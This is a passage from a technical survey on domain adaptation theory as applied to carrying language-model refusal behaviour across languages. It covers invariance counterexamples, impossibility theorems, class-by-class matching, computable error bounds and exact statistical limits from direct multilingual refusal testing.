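where α sets how much the distance counts. The method needs Swahili requests but no Swahili labels. It also does nothing to control the third term of the bound, the ideal joint error λ.

### Perfect alignment with opposite labels

An encoder that maps every request to the same point is perfectly language-invariant but useless, so the objective also includes the source error. Zhao and colleagues (2019), who replaced λ with the gap between labelling rules, show that low source error and perfect invariance together still do not guarantee low target error.

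The counterexample represents each input as a single number x. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and target inputs between 1 and 2. The example below treats the inputs as requests and label 1 as "refuse".

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Range of x | −1 to 0 | 1 to 2 |
| Harmful requests | −½ to 0 | 1 to 1½ |
| Harmless requests | −1 to −½ | 1½ to 2 |
| Encoder | z = x + 1 | z = x − 1 |
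| Harmful requests after encoding | ½ to 1 | 0 to ½ |
| Harmless requests after encoding | 0 to ½ | ½ to 1 |

Before encoding, one simple rule is right about every request in both languages: refuse if x lies between −½ and 1½. After encoding, both languages are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every measure of distance between them is zero. But harmful requests in each language now land where harmless ones in the other do. Whatever a classifier decides at a given z is right in one language and wrong in the other, so for every classifier

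ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) = 1.

A model that makes no mistakes in English therefore answers every harmful Swahili request and refuses every harmless one. The upper bound still holds, because λ has risen from 0 to 1.

A second encoder, which maps Swahili requests to z = 2 − x, would have worked. Requests in both languages are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the harmful ones now all lie between ½ and 1, so a single threshold classifies every request correctly. The training objective is zero for both encoders, and without Swahili labels or translations, nothing in the data favours the second one.

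### What the encoder discards

Johansson and colleagues found that the same ambiguity arises without a swap, when an encoder only chooses which features to keep. Their example can be read as one about refusal. Suppose two numbers describe each request, one for how harmful it is and one for how formal its wording is. In the English data every harmful request is informal and every harmless one formal, while in Swahili the pattern is reversed. An encoder that keeps only harmfulness and one that keeps only formality both align the languages perfectly and make no errors in English. In Swahili the first still makes no errors, but the second is wrong about every request. The true rule, which depends only on harmfulness, is the same in both languages, so this is pure covariate shift. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives a similar two-dimensional example, in which no amount of labelled source data and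 unlabelled target data can determine which of two axes to keep.

Let H be the set of all classifiers that combine an available encoder with a decision rule. Johansson and colleagues also prove that fixing one encoder cannot increase the divergence term of the upper bound or decrease λ, because it leaves fewer classifiers to choose from. During training, we can measure any fall in divergence but not any rise in λ.

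Their own bound separates what can be measured from what cannot. Assuming covariate shift, the target error is at most the sum of

- the source error, with each example reweighted to match the target wherever the source has enough data,
- a penalty for target requests that fall where the source has little or no data,
- the excess information loss, meaning how much more the encoder's discarded information matters for target labels than for source labels.

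Labelled source data and unlabelled target data are enough to estimate the first two terms, but not the third. The third term is zero if the encoder is invertible, meaning that no two requests share an encoding, but an invertible encoder cannot create overlap between languages that had none. Creating overlap between English and Amharic text therefore requires losing some information, and the guarantee depends on whether that information mattered for deciding what to refuse.

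The second term can be zero without invariance. The representation only has to place every Amharic request in a region that also contains a reasonable number of English requests, even if the proportions differ. Forcing the proportions to match can reduce accuracy, as Johansson and colleagues found with images of handwritten digits. They trained a domain-adversarial network with all ten digits in the source set and fewer and fewer digits in the target set. The network did steadily worse as they removed digits, even though the source data still covered every remaining target image and ordinary training on the source should have worked well. When they kept the network's encoder and retrained only the final classifier on target labels, accuracy came close to that of a model trained entirely on target labels. The encoder had kept most of the information needed, and the errors came mainly from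 applying the source's decision rule to it.

### Impossibility for any learner

A better training method cannot remove this ambiguity. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and colleagues show that covariate shift does not guarantee success, even when combined with either a small divergence or a small λ. In each case, for every learner given any amount of labelled source data and unlabelled target data, there is a task that meets both conditions but on which the learner, with probability at least ½, is wrong about at least half of the target inputs.

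The proof for small divergence places the inputs of the two domains at alternating points on a line. Suppose there are 1,000 requests in English and 1,000 in Swahili, and H contains only threshold classifiers, which refuse everything below some point. Two thresholds disagree only on the interval between them, and any interval contains almost equal numbers of English and Swahili requests, so the divergence is only 0.002. If all the English requests are harmless, the Swahili requests could still be all harmful or all harmless, and the learner would receive the same data in both cases. Its error rates on Swahili in the two cases add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. If the Swahili requests are all harmful, no threshold does well in both languages, and λ is 99.9%.

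The covariate shift assumption rules out neither case, because no point on the line belongs to both languages. The same is true of raw English and Amharic text, which also don't overlap.

The same paper shows that reweighting the source data, the method of Mansour and colleagues, can greatly lower or greatly raise a classifier's error on the target data. Suppose requests are points on a line. English requests are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and only those between 0.7 and 0.9 are harmless. All Swahili requests lie between 0.9 and 1. A model with a single threshold does best on English by refusing requests below 0.7 and answering the rest, so without reweighting it answers every Swahili request. Reweighting makes the English requests above 0.9 count for more, and the model learns to refuse there. This cuts the Swahili error from 100% to 0 if the Swahili requests are harmful and raises it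 from 0 to 100% if they are harmless, yet the unlabelled Swahili data are identical in both cases.

These theorems do not rule out guarantees under stronger assumptions. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples required grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, nearly all of those examples can be unlabelled target data, which are easy to collect. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) assumes a particular relation between the two domains and proves that unlabelled target data then determine the whole target distribution, including the labels. Its conditions include that every class occurs in the target and that no class's source distribution is a weighted sum of the others'. With two classes, the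 latter condition requires only that harmful and harmless requests be distributed differently in the source language. The assumed relation between the languages is much harder to check, because that would require target labels.

### When harmful requests are more common in one language

Perfect invariance causes a separate problem when the share of harmful requests differs between languages. If the representations have the same distribution in both languages, a classifier that uses only the representation must refuse the same share of requests in each, so it must make errors in at least one.

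Zhao and colleagues turn this into a lower bound using the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. To compute it, take the average M of two distributions P and Q, and then average their KL divergences from M:

D_JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Its square root, d_JS, is a true distance, so going from P to Q through other distributions is never shorter than going directly.

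Let π_S and π_T be the shares of requests that are harmful in the two languages, and r_S and r_T the shares that the model refuses. Write J(a, b) for the JS distance between a yes/no variable that is "yes" with probability a and one that is "yes" with probability b. The proof starts by going from π_S to π_T by way of the refusal rates:

J(π_S, π_T) ≤ J(π_S, r_S) + J(r_S, r_T) + J(r_T, π_T).

The middle term is at most d_JS(Z_S, Z_T), the distance between the two distributions of representations, because processing data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. For the outer terms, the share refused can differ from the share harmful only if the model makes mistakes, so |π_S − r_S| is at most ε_S. The JS distance between two yes/no variables is at most the square root of the difference in their probabilities, which gives J(π_S, r_S) ≤ √ε_S, and likewise for the target. Therefore

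J(π_S, π_T) − d_JS(Z_S, Z_T) ≤ √ε_S + √ε_T ≤ √(2(ε_S + ε_T)).

If the left side is not negative, squaring and halving gives the theorem:

**ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_JS of labels − d_JS of representations)².**

Suppose 1% of requests are harmful in English and 10% in the target language. The JS divergence between the label distributions is 0.0324, so the JS distance, its square root, is 0.18. Under perfect invariance the distance between the representation distributions is zero, and the joint error is at least ½ · 0.18², or about 1.6%.

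A simpler argument gives a much larger lower bound on the total error. With perfect invariance, the model refuses the same share r of requests in both languages. Its error is at least |r − 1%| in English and at least |r − 10%| in the target language, so the two errors add up to at least 9%. This 9% is the difference between two probabilities, which is a case of the total variation distance, or half the L1 divergence. Under perfect invariance, the total variation bound is always at least twice the JS bound.

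| Share refused in both languages | Least possible English error | Least possible target error | Least possible rate of missed refusals in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 9% | 90% |
| 5.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 45% |
| 10% | 9% | 0% | 0% |

The first row is the most worrying for safety. Even with a joint error of only 9%, a model that makes no errors in English would refuse 1% of requests in a language where 10% are harmful, so it would miss at least nine in ten harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues prove that using a separate encoder for each language does not help, because the argument depends only on the distributions of the encoders' outputs.

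A small departure from invariance removes the restriction. Without perfect invariance, the total variation bound on joint error becomes 9% minus the total variation distance between the representations. The bound reaches zero when that distance is 9%, where even the best possible language detector is right only 54.5% of the time. The theorem is therefore a reason to avoid erasing the last traces of language, but not to keep languages far apart.

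Zhao and colleagues saw the pattern the bound suggests when they trained domain-adversarial networks on pairs of handwritten-digit datasets with different proportions of each digit. Accuracy on the target rose quickly, in fewer than ten iterations, then slowly declined while accuracy on the source kept improving. The experiments cannot show how much of the decline came from the differing proportions and how much from digits that the encoder matched wrongly, as in the one-dimensional example.

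On parallel prompts, the share of harmful requests is the same in every language, so both lower bounds are zero. An encoder could in principle map each request and its translation to the same point without losing accuracy. A difference in the share of harmful requests therefore cannot explain the refusal failures that Aziz and colleagues measured on such prompts. The one-dimensional counterexample is still relevant here because half of its requests are harmful in each language, which makes both lower bounds zero, yet its error rates in the two languages add up to 100%.

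### Matching class by class

The counterexample and the lower bound suggest the same fix. An encoder could match the distributions of English and Swahili requests separately for harmful and harmless requests, instead of matching them for all requests together. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) calls this condition generalized label shift. It holds if, for each label y, the distribution of z given y is the same in both domains. Ordinary label shift requires the same of the raw inputs, which won't hold for two languages with different scripts.

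The guarantee for refusal is strong. If harmful requests have the same distribution of representations in both languages, a classifier that reads only the representation misses the same share of them in both. The same goes for over-refusals, so m_T = m_S and o_T = o_S. Tachet des Combes and colleagues deduce that

ε_S + ε_T ≤ 2 · max(m_S, o_S),

whatever the shares of harmful requests. If the model misses 5% of harmful requests and refuses 2% of harmless ones, its total error is 2.03% in a language where 1% of requests are harmful and 2.3% where 10% are. The sum, 4.33%, is within the limit of 10%.

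When the match is imperfect, their theorem for two classes becomes

|ε_S − ε_T| ≤ 2 |π_S − π_T| · max(m_S, o_S) + 2Δ,

where Δ is the larger of the two differences |m_S − m_T| and |o_S − o_T|. This bound contains no λ and no divergence between whole languages, so it isn't vacuous merely because the language is recognisable. But to estimate Δ one must know the missed-refusal rate in the target language, which is what a developer wanted to predict in the first place.

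Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore look for a condition that unlabelled data can test. They weight the source examples so that each class is as common as in the target, and then match the overall distributions. This implies generalized label shift if each class has its own separate region of the representation space and stays in it in both domains. For refusal, that assumes that harmful Swahili requests already fall in the region for harmful requests. That assumption fails in the one-dimensional counterexample, where the classes are equally common, so no weights are needed, and the overall distributions match perfectly even though the labels are reversed.

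The weights require an estimate of how common harmful requests are in the target language. Under generalized label shift, the refusal rate there is r_T = π_T(1 − m_S) + (1 − π_T)·o_S, which can be solved for the unknown share:

π_T = (r_T − o_S) / (1 − m_S − o_S).

If the model misses m_S = 5% of harmful requests and refuses o_S = 2% of harmless ones in the source language, a refusal rate of 11.3% in the target language gives an estimated harmful share of 10%. But suppose refusal has broken down in the target language, so that the model misses 60% of harmful requests there and refuses 1% of harmless ones. If 10% of requests are harmful, it refuses only 4.9% of all requests, and the formula gives a harmful share of 3.1%. We therefore can't tell from the refusal rate alone whether the model is failing to refuse or receiving fewer harmful requests.

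The method worked well on digit images. Tachet des Combes and colleagues built 100 tasks from two datasets by varying which digits each contained. The reweighted version of domain-adversarial training beat the standard version on all 100, with an average gain of 6.55%. In another test, they removed 70% of the source images of half the digits. Accuracy was 75.7% without adaptation and 83.2% with standard adversarial training, and reweighting added about 9 points more. These tasks suit the method because a handwritten 3 looks much the same in any dataset, whereas harmful requests in two languages may have less in common.

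Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, examine what class-by-class matching leaves undone. They first prove that it excludes overall invariance when the shares of classes differ. Let A be the distribution of representations for harmful requests and B the distribution for harmless ones, the same in both languages. The overall distributions are then π_S·A + (1 − π_S)·B in English and π_T·A + (1 − π_T)·B in Swahili, and they differ by

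(π_T − π_S)(A − B).

The difference is zero only if the shares are equal or A = B, and if A = B the representation contains no information about harm. A developer who trains for both kinds of invariance at once can therefore achieve them without losing that information only if harmful requests are equally common in both languages.

Luo and Ren also prove that when class shares differ between domains, no encoder can make the joint distribution of representations and labels the same in both. The source error therefore remains a biased estimate of the target error, as in the example above, where they are 2.03% and 2.3%. Correcting the bias requires matching representations class by class and weighting the classes correctly. Reweighting English so that 10% of requests are harmful raises its error to 2.3%, the same as the target error.

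For refusal, this criticism affects total error more than safety. A developer who reports missed refusals and over-refusals separately doesn't need the weights, because under class-by-class matching each rate is the same across languages. The weights still matter for choosing a refusal threshold.

The matching condition is hard to meet because "harmful" covers many kinds of request, and the mix varies by language. If Korean requests include many about *jeonse* fraud and English ones include none, the two harmful classes have different distributions unless the encoder erases the topic. Matching within narrower categories, such as fraud or weapons, would reduce the problem, but each category would need enough data in each language. *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) relaxes the assumptions differently, by allowing a certain share of the source domains to be arbitrarily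 corrupted. This could help if a developer collected refusal data in a dozen languages and some of the translations were bad.

### Universal translation and the value of paired sentences

The conflict between invariance and accuracy also arises in machine translation, where the output is a whole sentence instead of a yes or no. Zhao, Hu and Risteski (2020), in *On Learning Language-Invariant Representations for Universal Machine Translation*, study systems that encode several languages into one shared space and then decode from that space into any language. Consider two source languages, L₀ and L₁, and one output language. Suppose the encoded sentences of L₀ and L₁ are within total variation distance e of each other. Then for every decoder,

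error on L₀ + error on L₁ ≥ (distance between the two sets of correct translations) − e,

where an error is any output that differs from the correct translation.

The proof works like the 9% argument. Nearly identical encodings produce nearly identical distributions of output. If the correct outputs for the two languages have different distributions, the actual output distribution must be far from at least one of them, so many translations must be wrong. For example, if the French–English training texts are all parliamentary debates and the Nepali–English texts are all sports reports, the correct English outputs never overlap. With perfect invariance, the two error rates then add up to at least 100%. The theorem holds even though a perfect translator exists in this setting, and even with unlimited data and computing power.

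With many output languages, the encoder must keep a marker for which one to produce. For some pair of languages, the error is still at least half the largest distance between two sets of correct translations into the same language, minus e/2.

One of the theorem's two exceptions is a decoder that receives the original sentence as well as the shared encoding, because the proof assumes that the output depends on the sentence only through the encoding. The same exception applies to refusal in a language model if researchers align only the activations at the last word of a request. Later layers can still use the activations at earlier words, which may reveal the language. The lower bounds then don't apply, because the aligned vectors are not the only input to the decision.

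The other way to avoid the lower bound is to assume that the texts in all languages come from a common source. In the paper's model, each text starts as a meaning drawn from a single distribution, and an invertible function specific to each language turns that meaning into text. Correct translations into a given language then have the same distribution whatever the source language, so the lower bound falls to zero.

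Under this model the authors also prove a positive result. Draw a graph in which each language is a point and each pair of languages with a translated corpus is a line. If the graph is connected and each corpus is large enough, the system can translate between any two languages, including pairs for which it has no corpus. The error is at most

2ρ² · (sum of the training-error limits along a path between the two languages),

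where ρ limits how steeply the encoders and decoders can change, and error means squared distance between sentence vectors. For 23 languages, 22 well-chosen corpora would be enough, instead of one for each of the 253 pairs. Short paths give better guarantees, so a design with English in the middle does well, since no two languages are then more than two steps apart.

Parallel prompts express the same set of meanings in every language, so they come close to meeting the assumption, but real traffic does not. The theorem is also about translating sentences, and a model that translates a request correctly may still fail to refuse it.

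The positive result depends on translated pairs, which purely adversarial training lacks. Each pair matches a Swahili request to an English one and, where translation preserves the label, also provides the Swahili request's label. In the one-dimensional counterexample, a single correctly translated harmful request would show that the encoder had placed harmful Swahili requests on the wrong side of the threshold.

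## Bounds that can be computed, and the alternative of testing each language

A bound can help a developer only if it can be computed. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) reviews 25 bounds for classifiers that have no labelled target data. None of the original papers had computed its bound in full. Twenty-two of the bounds contain a term that nobody can estimate without target labels, usually some version of the ideal joint error. Of the other three, two depend on complexity measures that are intractable for neural networks.

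### Four bounds on neural networks

Breitholtz and Johansson then computed four bounds, two from the literature and two they had adapted themselves, on image tasks designed to be easy for the theory. In one task, networks had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The source and target both mixed plain handwritten digits with digits on photographic backgrounds, but in different proportions. In the other, networks had to recognise chest X-rays with no abnormal finding, using images from two medical datasets. In both tasks, the labelling rule was the same in source and target, and every kind of target image also occurred in the source. Even so, all four bounds initially exceeded 100% on both tasks.

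The main cause was the cost of learning from a finite sample. All four bounds use PAC-Bayes analysis ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"), which limits the average error of a classifier drawn at random from a distribution over network weights. One fixes a prior distribution before seeing the data and ends with a posterior centred on the trained weights. With m training examples, no change of domain and a free constant set to ½, the bound is

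average error ≤ 2 · (average error on the sample) + 2 · [KL(posterior‖prior) + ln(1/δ)] / m.

The KL divergence measures how far training has moved the weights. If the prior is centred on random starting weights, training moves the network so far that this term alone can exceed 100%. Breitholtz and Johansson used a known remedy, which was to train each network briefly on part of the data, centre the prior on the result, and then continue training on all the data. They computed the bound only on examples not used to choose the prior. With this prior, some of the bounds fell below 100%.

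The tightest bound came from work collected in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2017). If we draw two classifiers at random from the posterior, their average error is the rate at which both are wrong plus half the rate at which they disagree. Measuring disagreement requires no labels, so anyone can compare it across domains, and the difference is never larger than the worst-case divergence of Ben-David and colleagues. But the bound also includes the change in the rate at which both are wrong, and measuring that requires target labels. Breitholtz and Johansson had these labels for their experiment, but a developer facing a new language would not.

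A second bound from Germain and colleagues avoids that term but adds one for target inputs that never occur in the source. When the source is English and the target is Amharic, nearly all target inputs are of this kind, so the added term can reach 100%.

*PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* (Sicilia, Atwell and colleagues, 2022) extends the analysis to more than two classes, which would matter to a developer who sorts replies into refusals, answers and garbled text. Their bound, which they studied on more than 12,000 trained models, still contains a joint error that cannot be computed without target labels.

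All these guarantees apply to the average error of a network whose weights have been randomly perturbed. A developer releases one particular network, and its error could differ from that average.

### Why reweighting needs inputs in common

The best bound that Breitholtz and Johansson could compute without target labels was nearly as tight. It uses importance weighting, in which each source example x counts q(x)/p(x) times, where q(x) and p(x) are its probabilities in the target and the source. If 2% of source requests and 22% of target requests concern fraud, each source request about fraud counts 11 times. If the labelling rule is the same in both domains and the source covers every target input, the weighted source error equals the target error on average.

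The largest weight also multiplies the PAC-Bayes term. That weight was about 11 in both image tasks, so a term of 10 percentage points would become 110. The bound was tight only because the improved prior had made the term very small and because Breitholtz and Johansson assumed that the weights were known exactly.

Raw English and Amharic text share almost no inputs, so practically every weight is zero. The weighted error is then also zero, whatever the model does in Amharic.

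A shared representation might create some overlap. However, Breitholtz and Johansson did not compute bounds on representations, because the labelling rule may differ between domains in the representation even if it is the same for the raw inputs.

### Comparing a model with a critic

The divergence of Ben-David and colleagues reaches its maximum when a simple classifier can recognise the language, because it covers all pairs of classifiers. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, fix one member of the pair. They consider only the model h whose error they want to bound, and compare it with one other classifier, h′. The disagreement discrepancy is

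disc(h, h′) = ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′),

the rate at which the two disagree in the target minus the rate at which they disagree in the source.

Assume for now that the correct labelling rule f is the same in both languages. A disagreement with f is an error, so

ε_T(h) = ε_S(h) + disc(h, f).

This equation is exact, but nobody can evaluate the last term without target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg replace f with a critic, a classifier trained to agree with h on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. They then assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the correct rule:

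disc(h, f) ≤ disc(h, h′).

With n_S labelled source examples and n_T unlabelled target examples, both held out from training, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ

**ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + disc(h, h′) + √[(n_S + 4n_T) · ln(1/δ) / (2 · n_S · n_T)],**

where the first two terms on the right are the values measured on the samples. If a model has 5% error in English and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of English requests and 33% of Swahili ones, the bound is 35% plus the sampling term.

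The bound depends almost entirely on this assumption. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that the two are equivalent apart from sampling error. They defend the assumption by arguing that the critic is chosen to make a particular model fail, while the true labeling rule is not. If no simple rule fits the source data and contradicts the model on the target, they consider low target error more likely than a very complicated true rule.

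The bound was tested on 11 image benchmarks at a 99% confidence level and compared with methods that estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence. The table shows some of the results, with ordinary training in the third column and domain-adversarial training in the last.

| Method | Average gap between predicted and true accuracy | True error no higher than predicted | Same, adversarially trained networks |
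|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% | 2% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.7 points | 30% | 18% |
| Discrepancy bound, critic sees internal features | 28.1 points | 100% | 100% |
| Discrepancy bound, critic sees only output scores | 15.0 points | 98.9% | 75% |
| Same, without the sampling term | 8.3 points | 76% | 42% |

The bound stayed informative even when accuracy fell by as much as 70 points. It was less reliable for adversarially trained networks because that training removes the differences between domains, which the critic uses to find discrepancies. The critic then finds only a small discrepancy whether or not the model is making mistakes. A developer who aligns Swahili activations with English ones in this way would therefore also weaken the test of whether refusal carried over to Swahili.

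*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) tightened the bound by no longer rewarding the critic for disagreeing on target inputs that resemble source inputs. On a similar set of tests that included one text dataset, the average gap fell from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but the share of valid bounds also fell, from 98.9% to 93.4%. The general version of the bound adds back the ideal joint error for cases where the labelling rules differ, though the paper sets this term to zero in practice. If the critic can easily tell two languages apart, few target inputs resemble source inputs, so the change would make little difference.

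### A flaw in the critic's training, and its repair

A critic can't be trained directly on its number of disagreements because this number changes in jumps, so Rosenfeld and Garg trained it on a smooth substitute. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, December 2025) proved that even perfect training on this substitute can fail to find the largest discrepancy when there are more than two classes.

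The problem arises for inputs that occur in both domains. To maximise the discrepancy, the critic should disagree with the model wherever an input is more common in the target than in the source. With K classes, however, the substitute makes it agree whenever

K/(2K − 2) < p(x)/q(x) < 1.

For three classes, this covers inputs that are between 75% and 100% as common in the source as in the target. The critic misses disagreements on these inputs, so the measured discrepancy is too small. This makes the bound too low, and the true error may exceed it.

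Marchant and colleagues replaced the loss for disagreement with −log(1 − s), where s is the probability that the critic gives to the model's answer. Unlike the old loss, this one does not influence how the critic divides the remaining probability among the other classes. They proved that it finds the largest discrepancy for any number of classes, given unlimited data and a flexible enough critic. In almost 80% of 130 combinations of model and shift, it found the largest discrepancy of the methods compared. With very small δ, the bounds from both versions still failed more often than δ allows, and no training loss can guarantee that Rosenfeld and Garg's assumption is true.

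For a yes/no refusal decision, K = 2 and the lower limit K/(2K − 2) equals 1, so the faulty range is empty and the two losses are equivalent. The range is also empty when the two languages share no inputs. The flaw would matter mainly for a classifier with three or more reply categories and a representation where the two languages overlap.

*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) presents the most recent improvement, which removes a different term. It starts from a bound with three terms: source error, ideal joint error, and the largest discrepancy between the trained classifier h and any classifier in a class. It shows how to train h so that the source error drops out, except for an arbitrarily small remainder. The training ensures that h's disagreement with each candidate rule on source inputs exceeds that rule's own source error by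 at most this remainder. For a model that already refuses well in English, this would lower the bound by only a few points, and estimating the joint error would still require target labels.

### Applying the discrepancy bound to refusal

Nobody appears to have published a computed bound of this kind for refusal across languages. Recent studies are empirical or look for mechanisms. A systematic review by Lemofouet and colleagues sorts methods for safety in underrepresented languages into data adaptation, changes to the training objective, and changes to the model's internals, and has no category for formal guarantees. Mishra and Liu list language models as future work.

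The invented model from earlier can illustrate what such a bound might look like. Its miss rate is 10% in English and 60% in the target language, here Swahili, and its over-refusal rate is 4% in English and 1% in Swahili. On a test set where half the prompts are harmful, its error rate is 7% in English and 30.5% in Swahili.

| Critic | Disagreement in English | Disagreement in Swahili | Discrepancy | Bound before sampling term |
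|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 53% | 79.5% | 26.5 points | 33.5% |
| Copies the model in English and refuses everything in Swahili | 0% | 79.5% | 79.5 points | 86.5% |

The second critic exists if some direction in the activations records the language, say as 0 for English and 1 for Swahili. A linear critic can then give this number so much weight that it refuses every Swahili request, or answers every one, without changing any decision in English. At least one of these two critics disagrees with the model on at least half of the Swahili requests. Even a perfect model would therefore get a bound of at least 50%, which is better than 100% but still too high to be useful.

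If the critic uses only the model's refusal score, the bound can be much tighter. The critic that refuses everything has a discrepancy equal to the fall in the overall refusal rate, here from 47% to 20.5%. When the share of harmful requests is the same in both languages and over-refusal does not rise, this fall is at least as large as the rise in error, so Rosenfeld and Garg's assumption holds for the best available critic. But a developer would normally know that the shares are equal only if the Swahili prompts are translations of the English ones, in which case the developer also knows which Swahili prompts are harmful and can count the errors directly.

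The sampling term is a further cost. With 572 prompts per language and 95% confidence, it is

√[5 · ln(20) / (2 · 572)] ≈ 11.4 points.

Unlimited English prompts would reduce it only to 5.1 points. In the example, the full bounds would be about 45% and 98%, compared with a true error of 30.5%.

### Counting missed refusals directly

The figure of 572 comes from PolyRefuse, the parallel dataset that *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) introduced and Aziz and colleagues later extended. All 572 prompts are harmful, so any answer other than a refusal counts as a missed refusal.

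If the prompts are independent draws from some population of requests, the number of missed refusals follows a binomial distribution, and one can compute an exact limit on the underlying rate. *Available Guardrails* (2026) defines the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit as the largest error rate consistent with the number of errors observed. It is the rate u at which the chance of seeing that many errors or fewer is exactly δ. With no errors in n prompts, this chance is (1 − u)ⁿ, so

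u = 1 − δ^(1/n).

For n = 572 and δ = 5%, the limit is 0.52%. The same method gives limits for other results:

| Missed refusals in 572 prompts | Observed rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 57 | 10.0% | 12.3% |
| 321 | 56.1% | 59.6% |

The last row matches the average miss rate that Aziz and colleagues found in the least-resourced languages. Each limit applies to one language. For the limits for all 23 languages to hold together with 95% confidence, δ has to be divided by 23, which raises the limit for zero misses to about 1.1%.

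Bringing the discrepancy bound's sampling term down to 0.52 points would take about 270,000 prompts in each language. Some of the difference from a direct test comes from the statistical method. Rosenfeld and Garg use Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't give a tighter limit when errors are rare. For a direct test with no misses, it would limit the miss rate to 5.1%, ten times the exact limit. The more familiar normal approximation would make the limit too low, because with no observed misses it estimates zero uncertainty and puts the miss rate at exactly 0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using this approximation in evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points.

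Most domain adaptation theory assumes that target labels are hard to obtain, as they are when a doctor has to read each X-ray. A translated prompt usually keeps its refusal label, so a few hundred translations provide a labelled test set. Direct testing is therefore the better choice for any language with good translation available. It needs no assumption about critics or joint errors, and a developer can repeat it after every change to the model.

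### Where a direct test can mislead

An exact limit accounts only for chance in drawing the prompts. If a translation loses its harmful meaning but stays in the test, the model's appropriate answer to it is counted as a missed refusal. If 5% of the translations had this problem and the developer removed them, 543 prompts would remain, and the limit for zero misses would rise only from 0.52% to 0.55%. Translation errors that affect every prompt are a bigger concern. Stilted machine translation might be harder for the model to understand than a native speaker's request, and testing more prompts translated the same way would not reveal the difference.

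The judge can also mistake other replies for refusals, as Aziz and colleagues' judge sometimes did. If it mislabels a share a of the missed refusals this way, the true limit is the recorded limit divided by 1 − a. A recorded limit of 0.52% becomes 0.58% if a is 10%, and 1.04% if a is 50%. This share should be measured separately in each language, since a judge model may be least accurate in the languages where the tested model is weakest.

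A judge that looks only for harmful content also fails to distinguish refusals from failed replies. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined 200 answers in Chinese and Hindi, from four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, that the judge had marked as not harmful. Only 40% were genuine refusals, while another 51.5% deflected because of the language or failed to produce usable text. When asked to summarise the aim of harmful requests, the same models identified 99.2% of the aims in English but only 10.0–48.4% in four lower-resource languages. Their average rate of harmful answers was lower in these languages (52.7%) than in English (64.3%), at least partly because they understood less. Such a model could become more dangerous in these languages as its comprehension improves, even if its tendency to refuse stays the same. In the larger models,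 genuine refusals were the largest category in every language.

The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test, and Oppong and colleagues call for safety evaluation that goes beyond translated benchmarks. The prompts may not be independent. If the 572 prompts were 57 themes with about ten variations each, and the model always treated variations of a theme alike, a test with no misses would give a limit of 5.1% instead of 0.5%.

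A test that records one reply per prompt does not measure how often the same prompt would draw a harmful reply if repeated. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds that rate by sampling many replies to a fixed prompt and applying Clopper–Pearson limits. In its example, the model gave no harmful replies at a moderate level of randomness but four at a higher level. Aziz and colleagues removed the randomness, so their refusal rates don't show what a user could obtain by asking again.

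### Languages that nobody has tested

Direct testing cannot cover a language for which the developer has no prompts. To make a statistical claim about such languages, the developer must treat the tested ones as a sample from a larger population. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) provides a suitable framework, Aligned-PAC learning. It represents what developers want as a distribution over requirements, each consisting of a way to score errors, a distribution of examples and a threshold for acceptable error. The aim is a model that rarely violates a requirement drawn at random. The paper's main example is a self-driving car, but a requirement can also concern a language, such as "miss no more than 5% of harmful requests in Yoruba".

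Suppose the 23 languages that Aziz and colleagues tested were a random sample, and that the miss rate in each was known exactly. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average miss rate across the whole population could still exceed the sample average by

√[ln(20) / (2 · 23)] ≈ 25.5 points

at 95% confidence. More prompts per language would not reduce this figure, because it depends only on the number of languages.

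Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove a stronger guarantee for a model that passes in every sampled language. If more than a share ε of all languages exceed the threshold by more than a margin γ, the chance that n sampled languages all pass, with k prompts each, is at most

exp(−n · ε · (1 − e^(−2kγ²))).

If a model passed in all 23 languages tested, with 572 prompts in each and a margin of 5 points, the result would show with 95% confidence that at most 13.8% of languages exceed the threshold by more than the margin. Testing 60 languages with 139 prompts each would lower this bound to 10% and require about a third fewer prompts in total. A developer who wants guarantees for untested languages should therefore spread a fixed number of prompts over more languages. The theorem would not help with the models that Aziz and colleagues tested, because they missed more than half of harmful requests in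 the least-resourced languages and so would not pass in every language.

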